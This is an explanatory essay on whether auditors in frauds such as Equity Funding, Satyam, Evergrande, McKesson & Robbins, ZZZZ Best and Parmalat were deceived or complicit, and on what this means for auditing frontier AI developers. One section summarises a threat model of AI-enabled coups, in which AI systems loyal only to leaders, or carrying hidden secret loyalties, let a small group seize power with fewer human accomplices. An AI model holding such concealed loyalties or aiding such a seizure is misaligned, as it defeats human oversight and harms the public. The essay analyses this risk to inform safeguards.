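# Were auditors deceived or corrupted in major accounting frauds, and what follows for audits of AI developers?

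## What an audit checks and three ways it can fail

In an external financial audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and publishes an opinion on whether they give a fair picture of the company's finances. Lenders, investors and suppliers rely on that opinion because they cannot inspect the books themselves. Most countries require companies listed on a stock exchange to have an audit every year.

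Some companies have passed their audits for years while committing very large frauds. Arthur Andersen gave clean opinions to Enron, an American energy trader, and EY gave them to Wirecard, a German payments company, before each collapsed. In such cases, the auditor may have knowingly helped with the fraud, believed forged evidence, or had doubts and not pursued them. Readers can't tell from the published opinion which of these happened.

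### Who hires the auditor and what the opinion covers

A company chooses and pays its own auditor. Shareholders usually vote on the appointment, but the board nominates the firm. For companies listed in the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee the auditor, so that executives do not choose who checks their figures. The fee still comes from the company, so the auditor has a commercial reason to keep the client happy.

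Management prepares the accounts and the auditor checks them. The basic rules are in *International Standard on Auditing 200*, from the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), the profession's worldwide body. The auditor forms an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". A misstatement is material if one could reasonably expect it to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts, so accounts can be fair despite small errors. An auditor with no reservations gives an unqualified, or "clean", opinion. An auditor who lacks the evidence for that can qualify the opinion, decline to give one, or resign where the law allows it. A clean opinion does not guarantee that the company will survive or that its managers are competent.

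An unqualified opinion expresses reasonable assurance, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance. The auditor has to gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an "acceptably low level", which the standard does not express as a percentage. The auditor cannot be certain because most audit evidence is "persuasive rather than conclusive". Every audit also assumes that management has accepted a duty to give the auditor all relevant information and unrestricted access to staff. If managers are running a fraud, that assumption is already false when the audit begins.

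### Where the evidence comes from

A large company records far more transactions in a year than anyone could check, so auditors commonly examine the biggest items one by one and test a sample of the rest. If a company has 1,000 invoices, 10 of them fake, and an auditor draws 60 at random, the chance that the sample contains no fake is about 54 percent. The auditor may well miss a fraud that small. If 200 of the invoices are fake, the chance drops to about one in a million. When a fraud is large enough to prop up a whole company, the auditor will therefore sooner or later pick a false item and ask for proof of it. The fraud then goes undetected only if the proof looks right or the auditor lets the item pass anyway.

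The company itself supplies some of that proof, such as ledgers, contracts, copies of bank statements and answers to questions. The auditor can also go directly to an outsider, such as the bank that holds the company's cash or a customer who owes it money. A confirmation is a statement about a balance or contract that the auditor obtains directly from such a third party. *AS 2310*, the standard on confirmations from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates auditors of US-listed companies, says that evidence from a knowledgeable outsider is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

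The advantage disappears if the company can interfere with the exchange between the auditor and the bank. The auditor must therefore select the balances to confirm, send the request directly to the bank and receive the answer directly. If the bank replies to the company instead, the auditor has to ask the bank to resend the reply directly to the auditor. The PCAOB lists signs that someone may have intercepted the exchange, including a reply from an address other than the one on the request and a reply without a signature. The auditor can instead obtain the balance directly from the bank's records, for instance on its secure website. For cash that a third party holds, the auditor should use one of these two methods.

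None of this helps much if the person who answers at the bank is part of the fraud. Auditors should consider anything they know about a respondent's motives or bias, but they will seldom know that somebody has bribed a clerk.

### What the fraud standard asks about forged documents

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the rules that auditors in many countries outside the United States follow. In July 2025 it published a new version of its fraud standard, *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), which applies to financial periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026. For companies that report by calendar year, the first audit under the new standard will be for 2027.

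Auditors must plan and carry out their work to get reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement due to fraud. The IAASB accepts that a properly run audit can still miss one. Fraudsters may forge documents, leave transactions out of the books or lie to the auditor, and collusion makes the concealment harder to detect because it can make false evidence look persuasive. Managers are harder to catch than ordinary employees because they can often alter the records and override the controls that would stop others. Despite these limits, auditors may not settle for unpersuasive evidence. They must also make their choice of procedures partly unpredictable, which makes it harder for a manager to keep false entries out of the sample.

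Auditors must investigate a possible forgery only if they come to believe that a document may not be authentic. They might then ask the third party directly or bring in an expert. Signs that could prompt that belief include serial numbers out of sequence, an unexpected logo, or an electronic file last edited after the date on which someone supposedly finished it. But auditors don't have to run procedures designed to look for such signs, so a good forgery can pass an audit that complied with every rule. According to the edition of ISA 200 that Chartered Accountants Ireland publishes, an auditor is neither trained nor expected to be an expert in authenticating documents, and has no legal power of search.

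Audit firms and regulators disagreed about how far the duty should go. The earlier ISA 240 said that an auditor with no reason to think otherwise "may accept records and documents as genuine". According to the IAASB's staff-written *Basis for Conclusions* (2025), the board deleted that sentence as part of an effort to reinforce scepticism. Firms objected that people might read the deletion as creating a wider duty to authenticate documents. Regulators wanted the board to remove the same idea from ISA 200 too, but the board left that decision to a separate project on audit evidence. It also declined to ask auditors for a "suspicious mindset", because it wanted to keep ordinary audits distinct from forensic ones.

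That project is still running. In August 2026, the IAASB opened a consultation on three standards about evidence and risk (IAASB, 2026). In September, the board discussed a first full draft of a revised standard on confirmations (IAASB, *Latest on Our Projects*, 2026).

### One false bank balance, three auditors

Suppose a company reports €300 million in an account at a foreign bank, but the account holds €2 million. The audit partner, the senior accountant who signs for the audit firm, gives an unqualified opinion.

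A deceived auditor signs because false evidence led them to believe the financial statements. In this version, the finance director pays a clerk at the bank to answer the auditor's request. The partner's team writes to the bank and gets back a signed letter on the bank's paper confirming €300 million. The letter agrees with the ledger and with a year of forged monthly bank statements, and the partner signs in good faith. The auditor is a target of the scheme, and the clerk is a helper, someone who produces or supports the false evidence the auditor sees.

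A wilfully blind auditor suspects that something is wrong, or easily could, and avoids finding out. In this case, the reply to the request comes from a free webmail address, and a junior member of the team points this out. The partner has a deadline in a week and could lose a large client. He accepts a scan of a bank statement from the finance director instead of phoning the bank. Nobody has asked him to lie, but he hasn't quite been fooled either, because one call would have settled the matter.

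A corrupted auditor knows that the statements are false but still signs them or stays silent. This time the bank answers truthfully that the account holds €2 million. The partner shows the letter only to the finance director, and the two agree to put a forged letter in the file. The partner has become a recruit, a person who must knowingly help for the scheme to succeed.

The working papers, like the opinions, may look the same whether the auditor was deceived or corrupted, because a corrupted auditor has every reason to file the same forged letter that would have fooled an honest one. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs evidence from outside the file, such as messages between the partner and the finance director, the bank's record of what it sent, or the junior auditor's testimony. Within one audit firm, a partner may know of a fraud while the staff believe the forged letter and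 a reviewer at head office prefers not to ask, so the claim that "the auditor knew" means little until someone identifies who knew.

### What a court finding shows about knowledge

Much of the public evidence about auditors comes from lawsuits and disciplinary cases, which use their own levels of fault: negligence, recklessness and intent. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a competent auditor would have taken, and a claimant can prove it without showing what the auditor believed. Recklessness is more serious. It means that the auditor saw a serious risk and went ahead anyway or, under the test that many American courts use, made an extreme departure from ordinary standards of care. Intent means that the auditor knew of the falsehood and meant to mislead. The exact tests vary between countries and between civil and criminal law.

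How serious a fault a claimant must prove depends on the claim. The US Supreme Court held in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* in 1976 that investors who sue an auditor under the main American rule against securities fraud must prove more than negligence.

These degrees of fault match the three kinds of auditor only loosely. A corrupted auditor acts with intent. Wilful blindness is closest to recklessness, though criminal courts in some countries treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. But an auditor who failed to suspect what any competent colleague would have suspected may be only negligent. A deceived auditor may be blameless if the forgery was good enough, or negligent if, for instance, they wrote to whatever address the finance director supplied.

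A finding of negligence therefore does not show whether the auditor made an honest mistake or knew about the fraud. Claimants have good reasons to allege only negligence even when they suspect dishonesty. Negligence is easier to prove, and professional liability insurance often excludes dishonesty, so a claimant who proves fraud may collect less money. A settlement can end the inquiry before anyone tests what the auditor knew. A jury that acquits an auditor of fraud finds only that the prosecution did not prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, not that someone deceived the auditor.

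### Why the number of recruits matters for AI

For an investor who has lost money, whether the auditor was deceived or corrupted mostly affects whom to sue and for what. The distinction matters for a different reason to people who worry about the misuse of AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. Their summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to try.

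Even dictators today depend on soldiers to use force and civil servants to govern, and these people can refuse. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could weaken this check. AI systems that do the work of staff could be loyal only to an institution's leaders, they could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and a few people could gain exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. A usurper, meaning a person or small group trying to seize power illegitimately, would then need fewer people willing to help.

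If that is right, one sensible measure of a safeguard is how many more people it forces a usurper to recruit. The usurper has to find, persuade and trust each recruit, and any of them may refuse or report the plan. A rule that requires several more recruits restores a little of the resistance that usurpers used to face from reluctant soldiers and officials. Outside audits might be such a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes them for the leading AI developers, with four grades of confidence called AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

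The number of recruits such an audit adds depends on how it would fail. If the usurper can get a clean opinion only from an auditor who knows the truth, the audit adds at least one recruit, and more if the auditor's colleagues would notice. If the usurper can deceive the auditor, the only recruits it adds are the helpers needed for the false evidence, which in the bank example meant one clerk. A wilfully blind auditor doesn't have to be recruited either, and the forgery need not be good. An audit that a usurper could cheat may still be worth having, because the auditor might notice the odd address or make the unexpected telephone call. But a usurper who is confident of the forgery may accept that risk without recruiting anyone at the audit firm.

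## The case that large frauds need complicit auditors

When a large fraud collapses after years of clean audit opinions, many people conclude that the auditor must have known. If they are right, an audited fraudster needs at least one accomplice at the audit firm.

### Why an auditor should be hard to fool for years

Fooling an auditor every year is harder than fooling one once. Suppose an honest audit has a 30 percent chance of exposing a particular fraud. If the audits are independent, the fraud has about a 3 percent chance of surviving ten of them. In practice the fraud's chances are better, because the same team tends to repeat the same checks. A forged bank letter that satisfied the team last year will probably satisfy it this year too. Still, the auditor gets to know the business and has more chances to notice something odd.

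Many frauds also have to grow. Equity Funding, an American seller of life insurance and mutual funds that went bankrupt in 1973, invented insurance policies and sold them to other insurers, known as reinsurers. The AICPA's *Report of the Special Committee on Equity Funding* (1975), from the professional body of American accountants, explains how this worked. The reinsurers paid the company about 80 percent of a policy's first annual premium in cash. In later years, the company had to send them the premiums, which no customer was paying.

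Each $1 million of fake premiums brought in $800,000. If the company reported that 85 percent of the policies continued into a second year, it then owed $850,000 and had to invent about $1.06 million of new premiums to raise it. In the third year it owed money on both batches. By the end of 1972, about $2.1 billion of the $3.2 billion of life insurance on its books was fictitious. An auditor might honestly miss a few fake policies, but it is harder to believe that one could honestly miss the fraud when about two-thirds of the insurance was fake.

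The auditor also has reasons to tolerate what they find. The client may pay very large fees, as Enron did to Andersen. And an auditor who objects in the sixth year has to explain five earlier clean opinions, so staying silent becomes more tempting the longer the fraud goes on.

### When a bribe beats an honest report

Economists often analyse this problem with a model that Jean Tirole published in 1986. An owner employs a manager, and a supervisor to watch the manager. The manager knows whether business conditions are good or bad. The owner sees only the results, so they cannot tell a manager who worked hard in bad conditions from one who coasted in good ones. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of the true conditions. They can hide this proof but cannot fake it, so their only possible lie is to claim they found nothing. If revealing the proof would cost the manager money, the manager can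 offer the supervisor a share of that money to hide it.

A simplified version shows when such a deal pays. Let G be the manager's gain from a false report, which is the most they would pay for one. Let c be the fraction of any bribe that disappears in keeping it secret, for instance in fees for shell companies. Let L be what the auditor gives up by lying, meaning the expected penalty plus any reward for honesty. A bribe can leave both of them better off if

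(1 − c) × G > L

Suppose false accounts are worth €10 million to the manager, a fifth of any bribe is lost before it reaches the auditor, and an auditor who takes the bribe has a 10 percent chance of losing €30 million. The auditor would receive €8 million from a €10 million bribe and face an expected loss of €3 million. Any bribe between €3.75 million and €10 million would therefore benefit both the manager and the auditor. To prevent the deal, the owner would have to offer the auditor more than €5 million for reporting the truth.

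Auditors are easier to corrupt if the client can dismiss them for reporting honestly. An auditor who lies then keeps the future fees, which lowers L by that amount. When those fees exceed the expected penalty, L is negative and the auditor gains from signing even without a bribe.

Punishing managers more harshly can also make collusion more expensive to prevent. Kofman and Lawarree (1993) point out in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* that a manager who faces a heavier punishment may offer a larger bribe to avoid it. But their model assumes that a company's internal auditors can collude and external auditors cannot, so applying the result to an outside accounting firm requires dropping that assumption.

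A manager can also pay an auditor not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from the more familiar collusion, in which the supervisor looks and then misreports the result. An auditor paid not to look may never learn how big the fraud is, but they have still knowingly helped. They therefore count as a recruit, unlike a wilfully blind auditor, who looks away without an agreement.

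These models show when bribery is profitable, but they don't show that a fraudster needs it. In Tirole's model, the manager cannot forge evidence and so can bribe the supervisor but not deceive them. A real manager who can get a convincing bank letter for €50,000 has little reason to spend €3.75 million bribing an auditor who might report the offer.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence that paid auditors knowingly misreport comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits there. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and sent a report to the regulator. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average. Doing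 the work properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

With the regulator's help, the researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system, in which they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to these back-checks earned more. The remaining plants kept the old system. Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of those plants, so the researchers could compare reported with measured pollution under both systems.

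Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the back-checks found that 59 percent did. Auditors reported 73 percent of plants as just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it, while the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as legal. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent.

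Plants under the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

Honest mistakes would not cluster just below the limit. Some audit firms also worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants that weren't paying them. This suggests they knew how to measure accurately and chose not to when the plant was paying them. However, the difference within firms becomes statistically uncertain after adjusting for measured pollution.

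It is less clear exactly what the auditors knew. They reported even some very clean plants as just under the limit, perhaps because writing down a safe number was cheaper than taking a sample. Certifying a measurement that the auditor knows nobody made is closer to corruption than to an honest mistake, even though the auditor doesn't know how much the plant pollutes.

It is unclear how far the Gujarat findings apply to company accounts. Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together, so they could not isolate the effect of central payment, and they caution that other sectors may differ. A second team can remeasure a chimney's emissions ten days later, but an auditor has to learn a past bank balance from records that somebody can forge. The Gujarat auditors also risked little, because the regulator considered their reports useless and hardly reviewed them, while a large accounting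 firm has more to lose. False reports were also so cheap that plants had little reason to try to deceive an honest auditor.

### Equity Funding: auditors who joined

In 1975, a jury convicted three of Equity Funding's auditors of securities fraud and of making false statements. The evidence against them appears in *United States v. Weiner* (1978), the Ninth Circuit's ruling on their appeal. Julian Weiner was the partner in charge of the audits from 1961 to 1973. Marvin Lichtig supervised the work at the company until 1968, bought Equity Funding shares while he was still its auditor, and became its treasurer during the 1968 audit. Junior auditors asked to know more about areas that contained false information, but Solomon Block, Lichtig's successor on the audit, told them not to pursue those areas.

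Weiner suggested accounting methods that obscured the company's true position. He, and later Block, worked with company officials on ways to show the income the company wanted. The auditors left arithmetical errors uncorrected, including one that their worksheets showed they had noticed. Prosecutors withdrew the conspiracy charge before the jury deliberated, but when the Ninth Circuit considered whether the jury should have heard other conspirators' statements, it found abundant independent evidence connecting the three men to the conspiracy.

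The fraud was also crude, which supports the view that it needed the auditors' help. According to the AICPA, the company listed $62.3 million of fictitious loans to customers when it went bankrupt, and had made almost no attempt to create supporting documents. The committee concluded that customary audit procedures, properly applied, would have given reasonable assurance of detecting the fraud. But the accounting profession had an interest in defending its procedures, and the committee did not investigate what the auditors had actually done.

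Yet the company also worked hard to deceive auditors. For the 1972 audit, employees printed a list of loans that repeated genuine loans until the total matched the false figure in the accounts. They left out the borrowers' names and the first two digits of each loan number to hide the repetition. An auditor could pick any line at random and the company could produce a genuine file for it. If the auditor picked the same loan twice, employees supplied a similar file or forged one. They sent some requests for confirmation to colleagues and friends who had agreed to answer as borrowers. They sent another request, meant for a bank, to a mail drop under a similar name and signed the reply themselves.

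All this would have been unnecessary if every member of the audit team had joined the fraud. The likely targets were junior staff and new colleagues from Seidman & Seidman, an accounting firm that Weiner's office had combined with in early 1972. The 1972 audit was almost finished when press reports exposed the company in March 1973. Equity Funding therefore had corrupted some of its auditors but still needed helpers to deceive the others.

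### Satyam: the same failures, read two ways

In January 2009, the chairman of Satyam, a large Indian software company, confessed that he had falsified its accounts for years. About $1 billion of its reported cash did not exist. Indian firms in the Price Waterhouse network had audited the accounts.

In 2011, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the PCAOB fined the firms a total of $7.5 million. The regulators found that the auditors had let Satyam's managers control the sending and return of bank confirmations. In some cases, banks replied directly to the auditors with figures that differed greatly from management's, and the auditors did not follow up. The regulators treated this as a serious failure of audit work and quality control. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings.

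An Indian criminal court reached a harsher conclusion in April 2015, when it convicted the chairman and nine other people, including two Price Waterhouse partners, and sentenced the partners to seven years in prison. The next month, a higher court suspended the sentences and released the defendants on bail while they appealed.

India's securities regulator also concluded that the auditors had been complicit, and in 2018 it barred Price Waterhouse firms from auditing listed companies for two years. A securities appeals tribunal overturned the ban in 2019, ruling that the regulator had not proved that the firms took part in the fraud. The regulator appealed to the Supreme Court.

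People disagree partly about why an auditor would have a bank letter that contradicts the client's figures and do nothing. The auditor may have been protecting the client, or may have filed the letter without thinking. The convictions of the two Satyam audit partners are the strongest public evidence that they knew, but their sentences are suspended pending appeal, so Satyam is a weaker example than Equity Funding.

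### Evergrande: buildings that did not exist

In March 2024, China's securities regulator found that the main mainland subsidiary of Evergrande, a property developer, had overstated its revenue by about 214 billion yuan in 2019 and 350 billion yuan in 2020, or roughly $78 billion in total. The subsidiary had recorded apartment sales before it was entitled to. PwC's mainland Chinese firm had given it clean opinions for both years.

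Chinese authorities punished PwC that September with a six-month suspension and penalties of 441 million yuan, about $62 million. The finance ministry found that the firm had known of major misstatements in the accounts for 2018 to 2020 and failed to point them out. The securities regulator accused PwC of covering up and even condoning the fraud. About 88 percent of the site-inspection records the regulator examined did not match the work actually done. Auditors had recorded some buildings as ready to hand over to buyers when the sites were still empty land.

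PwC called the work unacceptable and dismissed six partners. Evergrande's liquidators had already sued PwC in Hong Kong earlier in the year.

If the ministry's finding is correct, at least some of the auditors were corrupted. But it is an administrative finding, and nobody has tested it in a criminal trial. The false inspection records alone would also be consistent with auditors who never visited the sites and preferred not to know what was there. As in Gujarat, these auditors would have known they were signing for checks nobody had made, but not necessarily how large the fraud was.

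### Would the frauds have failed without these auditors?

These cases show that some auditors join frauds. Bernard Madoff's accountant, who pleaded guilty to fraud, is another example. But prosecutors look for auditors they can prove guilty and have no reason to try an auditor who was fooled by a good forgery. A list of convicted auditors is therefore a poor guide to how often a fraud needs a complicit auditor.

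Even in a single case, an auditor's conviction doesn't show what the fraudster would have done with an honest auditor. The fraudster might have given up, kept the fraud smaller or made better forgeries. An auditor may also join a fraud late, to protect themselves after discovering that they have signed false accounts. Such a fraud survived its first years by deceiving the auditor, and the fraudster didn't seek the auditor's help.

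Equity Funding's managers used forgery where they could not rely on the auditor's cooperation. It is uncertain whether forgery would have been enough without Weiner and Block, because Block was also stopping his staff from asking further questions. At Satyam, the managers controlled the exchange with the banks, so forged letters could have deceived an auditor who knew nothing of the fraud. But an honest auditor who visited one of Evergrande's empty sites would have seen that there was no building. To deceive honest auditors, the company would have had to steer them towards finished projects or persuade them to accept paperwork instead of a visit.

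The Gujarat experiment comes closest to a real test, because the researchers removed the auditors' incentive to lie and watched what the plants did. The plants knew when the auditors were coming, and some may have run their pollution controls harder on those days. Even so, the new system removed nearly 70 percent of the average gap between reported and measured pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. Most of the false reporting had therefore depended on the auditors' cooperation, though smoke and waste water are harder to fake than a letter from a bank.

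## The case that auditors are usually deceived

A fraudster who can forge a bank letter convincingly may prefer an auditor who doesn't know about the fraud. On this view, fraudulent companies deceive most of their auditors rather than recruiting them.

### Why a fraudster might want an honest auditor

Bribing an auditor is riskier than deceiving one, because the offer reveals the fraud and an auditor who refuses can report it. If an auditor queries a forged bank letter, the finance director can blame a clerk, apologise and produce a more convincing forgery.

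In the earlier bribery example, a convincing forged bank letter cost €50,000 and the smallest bribe worth taking was €3.75 million. Suppose exposure would cost the manager €100 million, and the auditor has a 10 percent chance of refusing the bribe and reporting it. Bribery costs the manager about €13.4 million on average, mostly from the risk of exposure. A forged letter with a 5 percent chance of detection costs about €5 million on average. But the manager needs a new letter every year, and ten letters carry a 40 percent chance of exposure if the risks are independent. A single bribe might then be cheaper, unless later letters are safer because the audit team tends to repeat its checks.

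Corrupting one partner may not be enough to hide a fraud either. A large audit also has a manager, junior staff and a second partner who reviews the work, and American rules require the lead partner to hand over to a colleague after five years. If a scheme needs three of these people and each has an 80 percent chance of cooperating, the chance that all three cooperate is only 51 percent.

An honest auditor is also more useful to a fraudster than a corrupt one. Honest auditors can answer a reviewer's questions without lying, and they have no crime to confess in exchange for a lighter sentence. Their reputation helps the company raise money. According to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*, the president of the drug company McKesson & Robbins used his auditors' work to win over respectable bankers.

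Finally, the fraudster can prepare for the audit. Auditing standards are public, many finance directors trained as auditors, and a company that has been through several audits knows which documents the auditors will ask for.

### How companies have deceived their auditors

Many known methods of deceiving auditors involve faking evidence from outside the company, because auditors trust that evidence most. Fraudsters have forged invoices, contracts and bank statements, and some have set up shell companies to issue them, so that the supposed supplier has an address and replies to letters. Others have taken control of the confirmation process, as Satyam's managers did. Auditors can also ask the wrong party for confirmation, as EY did when it relied on trustees to confirm cash that Wirecard supposedly held in banks.

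A physical inspection is harder to fake, but a company can borrow somebody else's premises for the day.

A company can also show the auditor a genuine document and withhold another that changes its meaning. Suppose a customer signs a contract to buy €5 million of equipment, but a separate letter lets the customer return it all without paying. The company has not made a sale, but an auditor who sees only the contract will think it has. The Treadway Commission (1987), an American inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting, defined such fraud to include omissions as well as acts. Auditors can ask the customer to confirm the terms of the sale as well as the amount owed, but this fails if the customer is willing to keep the secret.

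Some fraudsters have split a large false sum into entries too small for the auditor to examine, as HealthSouth's accounting staff did. This takes a lot of work, because someone has to invent and record more than 20,000 entries of under €5,000 to inflate profits by €100 million.

### McKesson & Robbins: a trade that existed only on paper

At the end of 1937, McKesson & Robbins reported assets of $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. According to the SEC's 1940 findings (reprinted in SEC 1968), the false assets were mainly $10 million of inventory and $9 million supposedly owed by customers. All of them came from a trade in crude drugs that never took place.

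The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had previous convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. One was the assistant treasurer, another ran shipping and warehousing, and the third worked outside the company, managing the offices, mailing addresses and bank accounts of dummy firms.

On paper, McKesson bought drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which kept the goods in their own warehouses. An agency, W. W. Smith, sold the drugs to customers abroad, and a Montreal banking house, Manning & Company, collected the money and paid the suppliers. An auditor at McKesson's offices would therefore see neither the goods nor the payments. In earlier years the brothers had moved real money through the scheme. About $24.8 million left the company over the course of the fraud, and all but $2.9 million came back, disguised as payments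 from customers or transfers from Manning.

The auditor, Price Waterhouse, worked for Coster's companies for 14 years. According to the American Institute of Accountants (1939), which later became the AICPA, the auditors testified that they had seen monthly statements from Manning, the contract with W. W. Smith, a guarantee from the agency's supposed parent company in Liverpool, and a credit report vouching for the parent. All these documents were forgeries or worthless, as were the suppliers' confirmations of the stock, which came by post directly to the auditors' offices. Good practice would suggest such direct contact, but it protects an auditor only if the third party is genuine.

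The supposed customers were real foreign firms that had done no such business with McKesson, so honest replies from a few of them could have exposed the fraud. When the auditors discussed with Coster whether to write to customers, he asked them not to. They agreed, partly because the accounts seemed to be in excellent condition and partly because W. W. Smith had guaranteed losses of up to $900,000. The guarantee was not real, and it would have covered only about a tenth of the false debts. Inspecting the stock would also have exposed the fraud before mid-1935, because until then the drugs were supposedly in McKesson's own plant in Connecticut. But according to *McKesson & Robbins* (Baxter, 1999), Price Waterhouse had agreed when it accepted the audit in 1924 not to examine stock or write to debtors, so Coster knew from the start that he could ignore those checks.

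Price Waterhouse argued that no ordinary audit could be expected to uncover a conspiracy led by the company's president. The SEC disagreed. It accepted that the audits had largely followed the procedures then considered mandatory, but found that the auditors had lacked vigilance and curiosity. They spent only about 600 of the 1937 audit's 21,000 hours on the two units that contained the fraud. Yet the SEC doubted that checking every transaction would have helped by itself, because the same staff would have read more forged paper when they needed evidence from outside the records.

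The profession changed its rules within a year of the scandal. The American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948) include the October 1939 version. Whenever it was practicable and reasonable, auditors now had to attend the stocktaking if stock was a material item, and confirm customers' debts directly with the customers if those debts were significant. For goods in an outside warehouse, written confirmation from the warehouse was enough unless the amount was a significant share of the company's assets, in which case the auditor had to make further inquiries. The further inquiries were necessary because Price Waterhouse had already received written confirmations from the fake suppliers.

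These rules made deception harder, and a fraudster might now need people to pose as customers. Equity Funding later had employees and friends do this.

McKesson's controller testified that the fraud would have been impossible without collusion between the president, Coster, the assistant treasurer, the head of the stock department and somebody outside. But Coster would have needed some of these three helpers, who were brothers, even without an audit. He also had to deceive McKesson's ordinary bookkeepers, who recorded the false trades alongside genuine ones, and its directors, who said they had never doubted him. Much of the false paperwork that deceived the auditors was also needed to deceive the bookkeepers and directors, so the audit may have added only a few more forgeries for the brothers to prepare. According to Clikeman's *McKesson & Robbins*, the company's treasurer did the most to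 uncover the fraud.

### ZZZZ Best: a building borrowed for the weekend

ZZZZ Best was a Californian carpet-cleaning company founded by a teenager, Barry Minkow. By 1986 it claimed to earn most of its revenue from restoring offices damaged by fire or water, but this restoration business did not exist. One of Minkow's associates, who had a background in insurance, ran an appraisal company that vouched for the fake contracts.

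The accounting firm Ernst & Whinney became the company's auditor that year. Before ZZZZ Best sold shares to the public in December, the partner in charge insisted on seeing one of the largest restoration jobs, in Sacramento. Minkow's associates found a suitable building and borrowed the keys for a weekend by telling the people in charge of it that a possible tenant wanted a tour. They put up ZZZZ Best signs and arranged for a guard to greet the visitors, and the partner came away satisfied.

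He had seen a real building, but he could not tell from the visit who was working on it or whether it had ever been damaged. A call to the owner would have settled both questions, but Ernst & Whinney had agreed in writing not to contact the owner, the insurers or the contractors, supposedly for confidentiality. The company had also chosen the time of the visit.

Few of the people involved in the staging had to know its purpose or be recruited into the fraud. Whoever handed over the keys thought they were helping a tenant. For a later inspection in San Diego, ZZZZ Best leased an unfinished building and hired contractors to fit it out. The contractors could do that work without knowing it was meant to fool an auditor.

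The deception did not last. Ernst & Whinney resigned in June 1987, after an informant alleged that a major contract was fake. *Ernst & Whinney quit as auditor to...* (*Los Angeles Times*, 1987) reported that the firm told the SEC about the allegation and its concerns over the company's internal controls. The company collapsed that summer, and a jury later convicted Minkow on 57 counts. Ernst & Whinney had never given an opinion on a full year's accounts, so the case shows that a staged site can fool an experienced partner, but it doesn't show that the deception can last for years.

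### Parmalat: one auditor helps to mislead another

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003. According to *In re Parmalat Securities Litigation*, a ruling by Kaplan, the American judge who heard investors' claims, the company had reportedly understated its debts by nearly $10 billion and overstated its net assets by $16.4 billion. Much of the missing money was supposed to belong to Bonlat, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands.

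Grant Thornton's Italian firm audited Parmalat's subsidiary Bonlat and approved its 2002 accounts, relying on a document dated March 6, 2003, in which Bank of America appeared to confirm that Bonlat held €3.95 billion in cash and securities. The SEC alleged in a civil complaint that the Bank of America account did not exist and that the confirmation was forged. The same history appears in the Corte di Cassazione's *Cassazione Penale, sez. V, 20 luglio 2011, n. 28932* (2011), a judgment by Italy's highest court. Bonlat's figures then went into the group's accounts, which Deloitte audited.

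A simple check was enough to expose the letter. In December 2003, under pressure from the Italian market regulator, Grant Thornton asked the bank about the account, and the bank replied that there was none. There was reason to ask sooner. The Corte di Cassazione notes that in February 2003 investors could not understand why a group with about €3.2 billion in cash wanted to borrow another €500 million.

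Italian courts found that one of the Grant Thornton partners, Maurizio Bianchi, had joined the fraud, which makes this less clearly a case of deception. Grant Thornton had audited the group during the 1990s until Italian law required a change of auditor. In 2011, the Corte di Cassazione upheld Bianchi's sentence of seven years and four months. According to the Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano, the judges found that he had suggested fraudulent strategies for evading the new auditors' checks, and said his audit role had become a form of participation in the crime.

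Accounting Today's *Deloitte, Grant Thornton can be sued for Parmalat* describes a more specific allegation by American investors. They claimed that when Deloitte took over in 1999, Parmalat and Grant Thornton's Italian firm moved the fictitious transactions into Bonlat, a new company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit. Deloitte would then see the results of another firm's audit instead of the transactions themselves. Judge Kaplan allowed the claims to proceed without ruling on whether they were true. The Italian judgment supports the central point, that Bianchi helped keep the new auditors from finding the fraud.

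The evidence about his colleagues is weaker. Police also arrested Lorenzo Penca, who headed the firm, but an arrest does not establish what he knew. Cohen Milstein, a law firm that acted for investors, lists the accusations against both men. Blitz Quotidiano reported that a Milan court separately ordered the audit firm to pay €240,000 and confiscated more than €455,000, but the penalty does not show how many partners were involved.

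Bianchi's conviction does not settle whether he knew that the Bank of America letter was forged. If he knew, the letter was meant to deceive his colleagues, Deloitte and the regulator. If he didn't, Parmalat's managers deceived him about the letter even though he was taking part in the wider fraud. According to Blitz Quotidiano, Bank of America said after its acquittal in a related case that Parmalat insiders had committed the fraud with help from some auditors, though the bank had an obvious interest in blaming others.

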